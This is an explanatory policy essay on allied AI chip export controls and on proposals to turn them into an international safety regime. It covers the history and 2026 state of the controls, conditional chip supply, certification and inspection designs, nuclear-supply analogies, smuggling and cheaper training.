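# Proposals to turn allied AI chip controls into an international safety regime

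## The allied chip controls and how they stand today

Advanced AI chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and its successors, that are powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Developers use them to train and run large AI systems. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of these chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands have applied similar limits to their own chipmaking machines since 2023. The main purpose of these allied chip controls is to hold back China's military and AI industry.

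Between 2023 and 2026, think tanks and academics proposed a second use for the same control over chip supply. Under this arrangement, called a compute safety regime, the states that control chipmaking would sell chips only to states that make their AI developers follow agreed safety rules, and would apply the same rules at home. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The rules would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which usually require the most compute.

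Most designs centre on conditional supply, under which a state may import advanced AI chips only if it meets agreed safety requirements. Those requirements, and the checks that the state meets them, are called safeguards. Some designs add a chip registry, which records who holds which chips and where, or compute licences, which are official permissions to import chips, operate a large data centre or carry out a large training run. Others rely on governable chips, which have built-in features that report or limit their use.

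The existing controls are a denial regime. They keep chips from a rival but don't restrict how the countries that impose them use their own. A safety regime would also bind its members, including the United States.

### Why governments can control compute

Chips are harder to hide than trained models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy or send abroad in an afternoon. Chips come from a small number of factories, pass through customs and end up in buildings that draw megawatts of power. Each has a rated speed, so an official who knows how many chips a company holds can estimate how much computing the company can do. A seller can also refuse to supply chips, while ideas that have already been published can't be withheld.

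US firms, above all Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of them, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, produce most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The factories depend on machines from a handful of companies. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, US firms are the dominant or exclusive suppliers of several types of machine for deposition, etching and process control. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese firms together had more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the lithography machines that project a circuit pattern onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV)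 light. Japan is also strong in the ultra-pure chemicals and materials that chip factories use.

A supplier state is one whose firms provide a step in chip production that others cannot readily replace. No supplier state can keep its controls effective alone for long. CSIS judged that China by itself would need decades to replace the US machines, but that with Dutch or Japanese help its factories could be running again in as little as a year or two. Toolmakers in those two countries had mostly not competed with the US product lines, because a competing machine costs billions to develop and would win only a small share of the market. A Chinese market closed to US firms might have made that investment worthwhile. A safety regime would have the same weakness, since any supplier that dropped its conditions could take the customers the others turned away.

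James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), does not accept that chips are a chokepoint, because the industry spans many countries and chips a decade behind the leading edge are good enough for modern weapons. This is a fair objection to controls aimed at China's army. It is weaker against a regime for frontier AI, whose developers buy leading-edge chips in very large numbers and would pay far more for hardware and electricity to do the same work on old ones.

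### From a US rule to an allied arrangement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. The administration had consulted allies but acted alone, partly because Chinese firms were buying machines as fast as they could and partly to show that it would bear any burden it asked others to bear.

The rules covered finished AI chips and China's ability to make its own. BIS set the threshold at logic chips of 16 nanometres or below, working memory of 18 nanometres or below, and storage memory with 128 layers or more. It required a licence to sell anyone in China any of 11 types of machine used only to make chips at that level or better. Licence applications for Chinese-owned buyers faced a "presumption of denial", in practice a ban. BIS reviewed applications for plants in China owned by firms from trusted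 countries case by case, and soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year permissions to keep equipping their plants there.

A longer list covers general-purpose machines, which can make old chips as well as new ones. Whether these could be sold depended on their end use. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. SMIC's 14-nanometre plants could buy neither kind of machine, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the general-purpose kind. Because the same company could buy a machine for one plant but not for another, the rule worked only as far as the seller knew what each plant was making.

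In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the US controls. Some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding", and the three governments kept the terms quiet, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed two elements to CSIS: limits on exports of advanced lithography machines, and a promise that Dutch and Japanese firms would not fill the gaps left by American firms. The Dutch had already stopped licensing EUV scanners for China in 2019, so the new limits extended to the previous generation, immersion machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Japan's new rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Taiwan had also said it would support enforcement of the US foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

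BIS also tightened the chip limits. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 thresholds by making versions of its processors with links between chips just slow enough to fall outside them. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion and began judging chips by their total processing performance and their performance relative to size. Nvidia then built the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the yearly updates then stopped, and the second Trump administration considered loosening some controls. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips.

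The allies still have different rules on servicing chipmaking machines. US toolmakers such as Lam Research and Applied Materials may not maintain machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may, even if they can no longer sell those machines there.

### Why the allies went around Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states, already existed to coordinate such controls. It keeps common lists of arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It replaced COCOM, the West's Cold War embargo committee. Lewis recalls in his piece for CEPA that it was part of an effort to bring Russia into a cooperative order. China was then a small enough producer to leave out.

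Russia is still a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, where every decision needs unanimity. The members have no procedure for expelling anyone, so removing Russia would need Russia's own vote, and Moscow values its seat partly as a way to block proposals that might harm it. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that the members hold one plenary a year and can take up to three years to put a new technology on the control list, by which time Nvidia has usually released another generation of chips. Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, is not a member, although it adopts similar controls.

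So the willing states copied one another's rules outside the Arrangement. During 2024 France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy and others introduced national controls on advanced semiconductors, and between 6 and 8 September the United States, the Netherlands and Japan each expanded theirs. At the same time, BIS created a licence exception that let 24 listed technologies go more freely to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries had adopted or announced such controls, though not all of them qualified for every item. This is already a form of conditional supply, but the condition is that the buyer keep the technology from third parties, and it does not cover how the buyer uses the technology at home.

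The informal method was quick, but it left the allies without a common text or a body to settle disputes. CSIS found that European governments were also wary of any new regime that would name China as its target, because they feared it might hurt their trade. The informal understanding lasts only as long as each government finds it useful, and in 2026 the Dutch began to describe the understanding's limits in public.

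### The position in December 2026

The United States lets Nvidia sell two older processors, the H20 and the considerably faster H200, to vetted Chinese firms under licence, but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). President Trump announced in December 2025 that H200 sales would be allowed. On 15 January 2026 the US government published a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity that goes to US customers for domestic use, and may not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. The buyer must follow compliance procedures, including screening, and a third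 party in the United States must test the chips. The United States charges a 25 percent tariff on H200s that enter the country on their way to China.

Much of the trade that this allowed has stalled. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted the imports because it wants its firms to buy domestic processors. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still took $2.4 billion from licensed chips of this generation in China in the quarter to 25 October, which CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts at about 2 percent of its revenue. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had resigned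 as chief executive days earlier, has since returned. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he is again arguing that a blanket ban would only spur Chinese competitors. It is unclear whether shipments will resume.

**Chinese buyers abroad.** US guidance of May 2026 dealt with buyers that operate outside China but are headquartered there. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the controls still applied only when these companies bought chips, not when they rented time on them in someone else's data centre, often in Southeast Asia. BIS targeted such rentals with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

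Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence for chips going anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will serve a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips, close to the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Data centres that share workloads count as one.

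The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If a foreign data centre with no Chinese customers later takes on enough of them, its operator must seek authorisation for hardware it already owns, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to supply that information as a warning sign. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, which pick products and posts for users.

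The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Buyers with a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. At the same time, BIS repealed most of what was left of the Diffusion Rule.

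**Chipmaking machines.** In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The version described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* would ban exports of DUV immersion machines to any buyer in China. Five named companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) would face a presumption of denial on equipment, spare parts and servicing at all their plants. BIS now decides case by case which of a company's affiliates to restrict and may grant licences; the act would remove that discretion. US agencies would have 60 days to list the equipment and plants. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt equivalent controls. If it failed, it would extend US controls to their companies through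 the foreign direct product rule.

The Dutch government calls this reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an obvious interest in the dispute, but its account is consistent with what the Dutch had told Politico the week before. Sjoerdsma's immediate aim was to keep the act out of the annual US defence bill.

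He seems to have failed. Citing unnamed people close to the talks, Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the defence bill. The bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking. Negotiators softened one clause of the MATCH Act, so that foreign toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines rather than being banned from servicing them. None of this is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

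Lewis contrasts the 150 days with the almost three years spent negotiating Wassenaar. The comparison is a little unfair, since those talks covered all kinds of weapons and dual-use goods among dozens of states, while these concern one class of machine and two main partners. He also argues in the CEPA piece, more convincingly, that Europe's main security worry is Russia, and that governments that doubt American support against Russia are reluctant to take instructions about China. A safety regime would need the same governments as willing co-owners. A Dutch cabinet that has just seen its export policy overridden might refuse to pool it any further, or it might prefer a shared institution in which it has a vote to being bound by a US statute.

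### What a safety regime could reuse, and what it would lack

Under nearly all of these measures, a buyer's access to chips depends on where it is and where its parent company has its headquarters. Export law lets a US company buy as many Blackwells as it can afford and train any model on them without testing the result. Under a safety regime, access would depend on the buyer's conduct, and the same standard would apply in California as in Malaysia. A denial regime succeeds when the target gets no chips, whereas conditional supply succeeds when the target accepts the conditions and gets the chips. Suppliers' promises to sell would therefore have to be as credible as their threats to refuse.

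The control lists would carry over with little change. They already define in measurable terms which chips and machines are controlled, and officials in several countries know how to amend them. The licensing offices would carry over as well. BIS has shown with the H200 that it can attach caps, customer screening and outside testing to a sale. But that testing covers the chips' performance and security, and licensing officers have no particular training in judging an AI developer's safety practices.

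The limits on export-control offices' legal powers may be a bigger obstacle. CSIS notes that many of these powers, in the United States and elsewhere, can be used only to counter weapons of mass destruction, and that BIS took care in 2022 to tie its rules to China's nuclear and missile programmes. Some governments would probably need new legislation before they could withhold chips from a friendly country because its laboratories skip safety tests.

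End-use checks have moved closest to what a safety regime needs, and the November rule is the best example. It measures compute in aggregate, covers rented as well as owned chips and continues to apply after the sale. Its threshold is also low enough to be useful, since some 750 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well short of a frontier training run. A rule of this kind with a different trigger would therefore catch every cluster that mattered, but only where operators were honest or someone checked. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Indian Express also cites a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest training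 on banned Blackwells. That evidence is indirect but consistent with earlier claims by US officials.

A few hundred unaccounted-for chips would do a safety regime little harm, but tens of thousands in one uninspected building would defeat it. Finding such a building would depend on the kind of intelligence on front companies and rerouted shipments that allied governments already share about China. Members of a safety regime would also have to accept partners looking for the same signs on their own territory.

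The present controls lack the other parts of a safety regime. They set no safety standard for importing states to meet. End-use checks cover where chips are and who uses them, and the allied arrangement gives foreign inspectors no right to enter an American or Dutch data centre and ask what a company is training there. Most importantly, the supplier states have no obligations to their customers. Within a year, the H200 went from a presumption of denial to licensed sale under a cap, and then to a halt that Nvidia has not explained. A government considering whether to put its AI industry under outside safeguards in return for chips would want to know who could make the United States keep its side of the bargain.

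## Supplying chips only to states that regulate frontier AI

Three proposals from 2023 and 2024 set out the terms of conditional supply in some detail. They cover violations by buyers more thoroughly than violations by suppliers.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) takes its title from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which paired the promotion of civilian nuclear energy with limits on its dangers. Under O'Keefe's plan, members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits (especially with states that would otherwise gain little) and coordinate so that outsiders can't undercut them. These commitments depend on one another, because shared benefits compensate states for regulating, and export controls keep chips from a country that might attract developers with looser rules.

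*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an International AI Agency (IAIA), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to develop safeguards and monitor whether states meet them. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the newest AI chips to any state that did not comply. The ban would not cover small purchases or ordinary chips. Belfield and his co-authors had earlier estimated that the newest AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

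The oldest of the three designs comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify states rather than firms or AI projects. Under this "jurisdictional certification", certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips to those states. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

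### Who writes the standard and who checks it

In all three designs, national governments make the binding law. O'Keefe thinks states guard their sovereignty too closely to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Members would negotiate common standards, a central organisation would publish them, and each member would write them into its own law. He models this on the IAEA's safety standards and the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

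O'Keefe wants the standards to be narrow. Developers would test a model for specific dangerous capabilities before releasing it. If it had none that added to large-scale risks, the international rules would leave any further regulation to national policy. Otherwise, they would determine whether and how the developer could release it. He admits that the full content of the standards is an open question, because nobody yet knows how to solve all the safety problems.

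Belfield expects the standard to develop from the work of the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models. If these institutes agree on the best way to evaluate a risk, and each country adopts that method in its regulations, they have in effect written a standard. International AI summits would settle broader policy until the agency could take over. In the certification design, the IAIO would write the standards with national regulators, and every certified state would have to license large training runs, AI developers and data centres.

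The designs differ more over inspection. Belfield's agency would examine companies and their data centres. It would first compare what companies had published with what they had promised, then monitor computing remotely with cryptographic methods, and might eventually send inspectors. The IAIO would examine the state's regulator instead. Its auditors would check whether the state's law met the standard and whether the state could enforce it, while the state's own officials would deal with the companies.

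Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement largely to protect secrets. An international inspector who learned how a leading developer trains its models might tell a rival government. States without enough technical staff could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, but would still impose any penalties themselves. O'Keefe would combine inspections by the central organisation with peer reviews between members. He also expects powerful members to use their intelligence services, law enforcement and diplomacy to find and correct lapses.

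Auditing the regulator is less demanding for states, but it is a weak check on a government that does not want to find violations. O'Keefe worries that governments will be lenient with their national champions. The IAIO could borrow from the FATF, which assesses whether a country achieves 11 practical outcomes as well as whether it has the right laws. But an auditor who visits every few years might learn about a skipped safety test long after the model had spread. The inspectors Belfield proposes could find out sooner, but they would need access that companies would probably oppose. He notes that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets.

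### Losing access and getting it back

Under *Chips for Peace*, a state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier AI hardware and software. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, exporters would stop large shipments of new chips to such a state. Under the third design, an uncertified state could lose its chip supply and its foreign customers for AI products.

Trager and colleagues also try to make these penalties automatic. Normally a government must find the political will to punish a breach, and it may hope that others will bear the cost instead. Their strongest version of certification would require each state to put the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Trade with an uncertified state would then stop by default, and anyone who wanted an exception would have to argue for it. They acknowledge that if one or two large markets left, others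 might follow, and the scheme might shrink to a voluntary version or collapse.

Readmission is the least developed part of all three proposals. Belfield writes that exclusion need not be permanent and that participating states can reassess a country once it complies, but he sets no deadline and provides no appeal. O'Keefe opens membership to most states willing to accept the package but describes no procedure for readmission.

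Trager and colleagues describe no formal route either, though they would have the IAIO help states reach the standard. They cite a 2016 audit in which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air safety, found a serious problem in the Kyrgyz Republic. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, other countries donated courses, and the Kyrgyz authorities resolved the problem. Such help would suit a government that lacked the skill to comply, but one that disagreed with the finding would need somewhere to contest it.

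Belfield also leaves it unclear who makes the final decision. In his abstract the agency certifies states, but in the main text the participating states do the reassessing. Trager and colleagues are more explicit. They expect certification to be necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient, so a government could set up a regulator and pass an audit, and suppliers could still refuse it chips for other reasons.

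Aviation and shipping show that the basic mechanism can work. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Ports can detain or turn away ships from states that don't meet International Maritime Organization (IMO) rules. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in passengers, and that the share of countries complying with FATF recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022.

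The accident figures also reflect 75 years of improvements in aircraft, and the authors concede that the FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to measure. The aviation and FATF records are better evidence that states will change their rules to keep market access than that the new rules prevent harm.

Trade law would probably allow the restrictions. World Trade Organization agreements have exceptions for safety and for essential security interests, but they forbid arbitrary discrimination. According to Trager and colleagues, a panel might consider how important the aim was, how far the controls served that aim, how much they restricted trade and whether a milder alternative was available. They think controls based on agreed international standards would probably meet this test. A supplier state that exempted its own companies from those standards would find its controls harder to defend.

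### When a state would join

A simple calculation shows what the bargain depends on. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let A be the value to a state of allied chips, and q the share of that value it could replace from outside the regime with home-made, smuggled or rented chips. Let b be the value of the benefits that members share with it, and c the cost of complying. Outside the regime the state has qA. Inside it has A + b − c. It therefore joins if

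A(1 − q) + b > c.

If A = 10 and c = 4, then without shared benefits the state joins when 10(1 − q) is greater than 4, which means q must be below 0.6. If b = 2, it joins when q is below 0.8. Modest benefits can therefore make up for fairly leaky controls, which is a practical reason for O'Keefe to combine benefit-sharing with export controls.

The cost c includes any strategic advantage a government gives up by regulating, as well as the paperwork. A government that wants to develop frontier AI in secret for its armed forces might put c at 15. With A = 10 and b = 2, that state would stay out even if q were zero. Conditional supply works on governments that mildly dislike regulation or don't want to make the effort, but much less well on those with a strong reason to avoid it.

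The formula also assumes that suppliers deliver. If the state expects delivery only with probability p, and would otherwise fall back on its outside sources, the first term becomes pA(1 − q). At p = 0.7, with no shared benefits, the limit on q drops from 0.6 to about 0.43. Changes like those in US policy on the H200 would lower any buyer's estimate of p, as would a rule that certification does not guarantee supply. A buyer that doubted delivery would have reason to invest in other sources of chips, which would raise q over time.

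The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues would give states a reason to join that doesn't depend on chips being scarce. A state that could replace 90 percent of the value of allied chips would lose only 1 by going without them, far less than the compliance cost of 4. If selling AI products to certified markets were worth another 4, the state would lose 5 by staying out, so it would join. The ban would be difficult to enforce because customs officers can't stop an AI service delivered over the internet the way they can stop a crate of processors. Trager and colleagues accept that controls would have to evolve to deal with software.

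The same ban is also the best way in the three designs to put pressure on the United States, which can't easily be denied chips that its own companies design. In principle, Taiwan could refuse to fabricate those chips and the Netherlands could refuse to supply the lithography machines. Belfield considers a similar threat when he asks whether allies could build a frontier AI project without the United States. He doubts they could make the threat credible, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. Refusing uncertified American AI would be easier than refusing to make American chips, but it would still deprive the importing countries of services they use, and the United States would probably retaliate.

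### Why new chips matter more than old ones

A state could join, import as many chips as it could afford and then stop complying. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile usefully because each generation goes out of date within years or even months, so companies have to keep buying to stay competitive. A supplier can therefore hurt even a state that owns plenty of chips by stopping future deliveries.

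Suppose chip performance doubles every two years. After four years without imports, a country would need four old chips, with the space and electricity to run them, to match one new chip elsewhere. Its developers would lose customers to competitors who could train larger models and run them more cheaply. This would be a serious threat to a government that values its AI industry.

An expelled state would still have its old chips, and they would run as fast as before. With 100,000 H100s, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months at 40 percent of their peak speed. That is three times the 10²⁶ FLOP that Belfield gives as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Losing access to future chips would punish a government over several years, but it would not stop a dangerous training run next month. Chinese companies were interested in the H200 even while newer Blackwell and Rubin chips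 were on sale elsewhere, which also suggests that an older generation keeps much of its value when a buyer can get nothing better.

Belfield's argument therefore holds for governments that want to compete at the frontier, but the proposal gives little protection against a state that wants one particular capability and already has the computers to produce it.

### The parallel with nuclear supply

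Belfield calls the Secure Chips Agreement a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for AI chips, and he has Article III of the treaty in mind. According to the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the article's first paragraph requires each member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, so that it does not divert nuclear energy to weapons. The second paragraph bars members from providing nuclear material, or equipment for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is subject to safeguards.

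Belfield describes the export rule in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bar on exports to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. The treaty's wording, quoted by the Zangger Committee (2026), a group of nuclear exporters, is narrower. It requires safeguards on the material but does not require the exporter to certify the importing state as a whole. The committee's conditions of supply for countries outside the treaty also require safeguards on what the exporter sends and on the material that passes through the plant receiving it. Such a country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and keep them out of a plant it built itself.

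The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), another club of exporters, is a closer match. Its members now require "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities and not just the imported items, though they failed to agree on this in the 1970s. Under Belfield's rule, a state that wanted to import chips would likewise have to regulate all its frontier AI, including models that its developers trained on chips from elsewhere.

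The group has also made an exception for a large customer that wouldn't accept its terms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group* records that the members exempted India from the full-scope requirement on 6 September 2008. Before that, Russia and China had honoured older contracts with India and Pakistan, and Russia had sold India nuclear fuel on grounds of safety. A chip regime would face the same pressures from existing orders and important buyers. Its members would be wise to decide at the start which contracts the rule covers and who may grant an exemption.

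The technical comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium has some merit. Belfield likens a frontier training run to uranium enrichment because both need scarce equipment and large, visible plants. He adds that each type of dual-use item the NSG controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. By that measure, chips are easier to control.

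O'Keefe is more cautious about his own analogy, mainly because AI has far more harmless and useful applications than highly enriched uranium, the kind that can go into a bomb. A ban on importing such uranium would affect few hospitals or banks, but a chip embargo could affect all of them. This makes access to chips a more attractive reward. It also makes withholding them more expensive for the supplier, whose companies lose ordinary sales, and harder to justify to people who had nothing to do with the breach.

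He also warns against copying nuclear inspections, which took decades to develop, because data centres will need different methods. Nobody knows yet whether inspectors could monitor AI computing reliably at a cost that states and their citizens would accept, or whether hardware-based checks would withstand a well-funded opponent. Members also might not pay for the inspectorate, since arms control bodies have often been short of money.

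O'Keefe thinks his plan works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. National security could undermine both assumptions, because governments may commission or develop systems themselves. Nuclear safeguards never relied on governments to police a private industry, because states have run nuclear weapons programmes from the beginning. The certification scheme leaves military AI to separate agreements, so a government could avoid certification by moving a project from a company to its defence ministry.

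Trager and colleagues also point out that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council shared an interest in preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas their interests in AI diverge more. Some might see an inspection system as a chance to learn about a rival's leading companies.

Another difference between the two technologies is that enriched uranium is a physical substance, while an AI developer's most valuable product is a file. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have objected that software is intangible, and Belfield replies that training it still takes costly equipment and a great deal of power. This is a good answer for training, but Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes much less computing than creating one, so a country with few chips could use a model its spies stole. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company reached the third of the five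 security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees from stealing a model, but not a capable state.

O'Keefe therefore suggests that members require strong security for models and extend export controls to the weights of risky ones (the numbers that make up a trained model). The US government has since moved in that direction. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to control exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government withdrew the rule but kept the legal power behind it. In 2026 it sent a letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer, requiring a licence before the company could supply its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July,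 with tighter guardrails.

The letter shows that a supplier state can also quickly restrict finished models. It applied to foreigners from every country, regardless of how well that country regulated AI, so it was not conditional supply. It would give a government thinking of joining a safety regime another reason to ask for firm promises of access.

### Smuggling and compute havens

Belfield accepts that a supply rule gives people a reason to smuggle chips, develop their own or find ways to train good models with less computing power. He replies that existing export controls already create these incentives. He also wrote in 2024 that, in most assessments, smuggling was small in scale, and that countries trying to build an independent chip industry were years if not decades away from having one.

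The first reply holds as long as the regime excludes roughly the same countries as the current controls. If it refused chips to a rich state in the Gulf or Southeast Asia for lax regulation, it would create a new group of motivated buyers for smuggled chips, some of them in places where chips are already traded. But a legal way to buy chips would also give some of the smugglers' current customers a reason to comply.

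His estimate of smuggling now looks less reliable, given Jensen Huang's remarks to senators and the November rule's list of high-risk countries. Neither establishes how many chips have been smuggled, but a new regime should not be based on the assumption that the number is trivial.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) says the export controls assume that officials can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted buyer from renting the same computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provided none of these abilities. The November rule has since extended the controls to rentals but has not solved the verification problem.

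Belfield uses the term "compute haven" for a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated, much as a tax haven attracts money. He thinks the regime's members would refuse to export chips to such a country, because unsafe systems built there could harm them and because their own companies would face competitors that avoided the cost of complying with the rules.

One answer is that the seller profits immediately, while all the members share the risk. The licensed H200 sales to China show that a supplier's view of its own interest can change quickly, even about selling to a rival. They do not refute Belfield, since those were older chips sold under conditions.

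A haven could also appear inside the coalition if a supplier neglects to regulate its own frontier AI. The supply rule gives the other members no obvious way to deal with this, since they may need the supplier's technology more than it needs theirs.

### Cheaper training and training spread across many sites

Belfield's scheme depends on the best AI systems continuing to need more computing power. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and GPT-4, released in 2023, took 10,000 times as much. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. A training run on that scale would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, about five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment, so no state could build the facility for it from smuggled parts.

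He says his proposals would be much less compelling if more computing stopped producing better models, if companies could not gather enough electricity in one place, or if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly.

A supply rule that covered only very large chip purchases would become less effective as training algorithms improved. At the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier, a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year (an illustrative rate), an equally capable model would take about 1,200 chips after three years. The rule would then no longer prevent anyone from building it.

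How much this matters depends on what the state wants. If it wants a competitive AI industry, exclusion will still put it at a disadvantage, because its rivals will have the better algorithms too and will run them on more and newer chips. In that case, q in the joining condition may hardly change. If it wants a fixed ability, such as a model good enough to help break into foreign networks, cheaper training pushes q towards one. The regime would therefore keep its influence over ambitious commercial competitors for longer than over governments with a narrower and possibly more dangerous aim.

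Regulators would have to decide how the compute threshold for scrutiny should change over time. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it catches only the few largest models. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ FLOP as an example and would adjust the threshold for gains in efficiency, which could mean lowering it. A rising threshold keeps the burden small but lets models with capabilities once considered dangerous fall outside the rules, while a falling one brings in universities and small companies. To set the threshold properly, the international body would need to know how efficient the best algorithms are. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate this from the amount of computing a developer used and the model's test scores, without learning the algorithms themselves.

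One response is to restrict the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with much more drastic aims than the three designs. Its Article VIII would ban research into more efficient AI chips, and the paper also aims to prevent research into ways of making chips that inspectors could not track. It acknowledges that other approaches to AI might catch up with today's machine learning. It cites two legal precedents, US rules that treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

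This would be much harder to police than chip sales, because research involves no shipments for customs to stop. It would also weaken Belfield's main lever, the threat to withhold the next generation of chips. If chips stopped improving, old ones would not go out of date, and the threat would have little effect. A regime that froze chip design would need another way to control the chips that states already owned.

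The events of 2026 suggest that AI developers still need the newest chips, even as training gets cheaper. If leading Chinese developers did train on banned Blackwells, they took a legal and commercial risk that they would have had little reason to take if older or domestic processors could do the same work. But these companies compete near the frontier, where the demand for computing is greatest.

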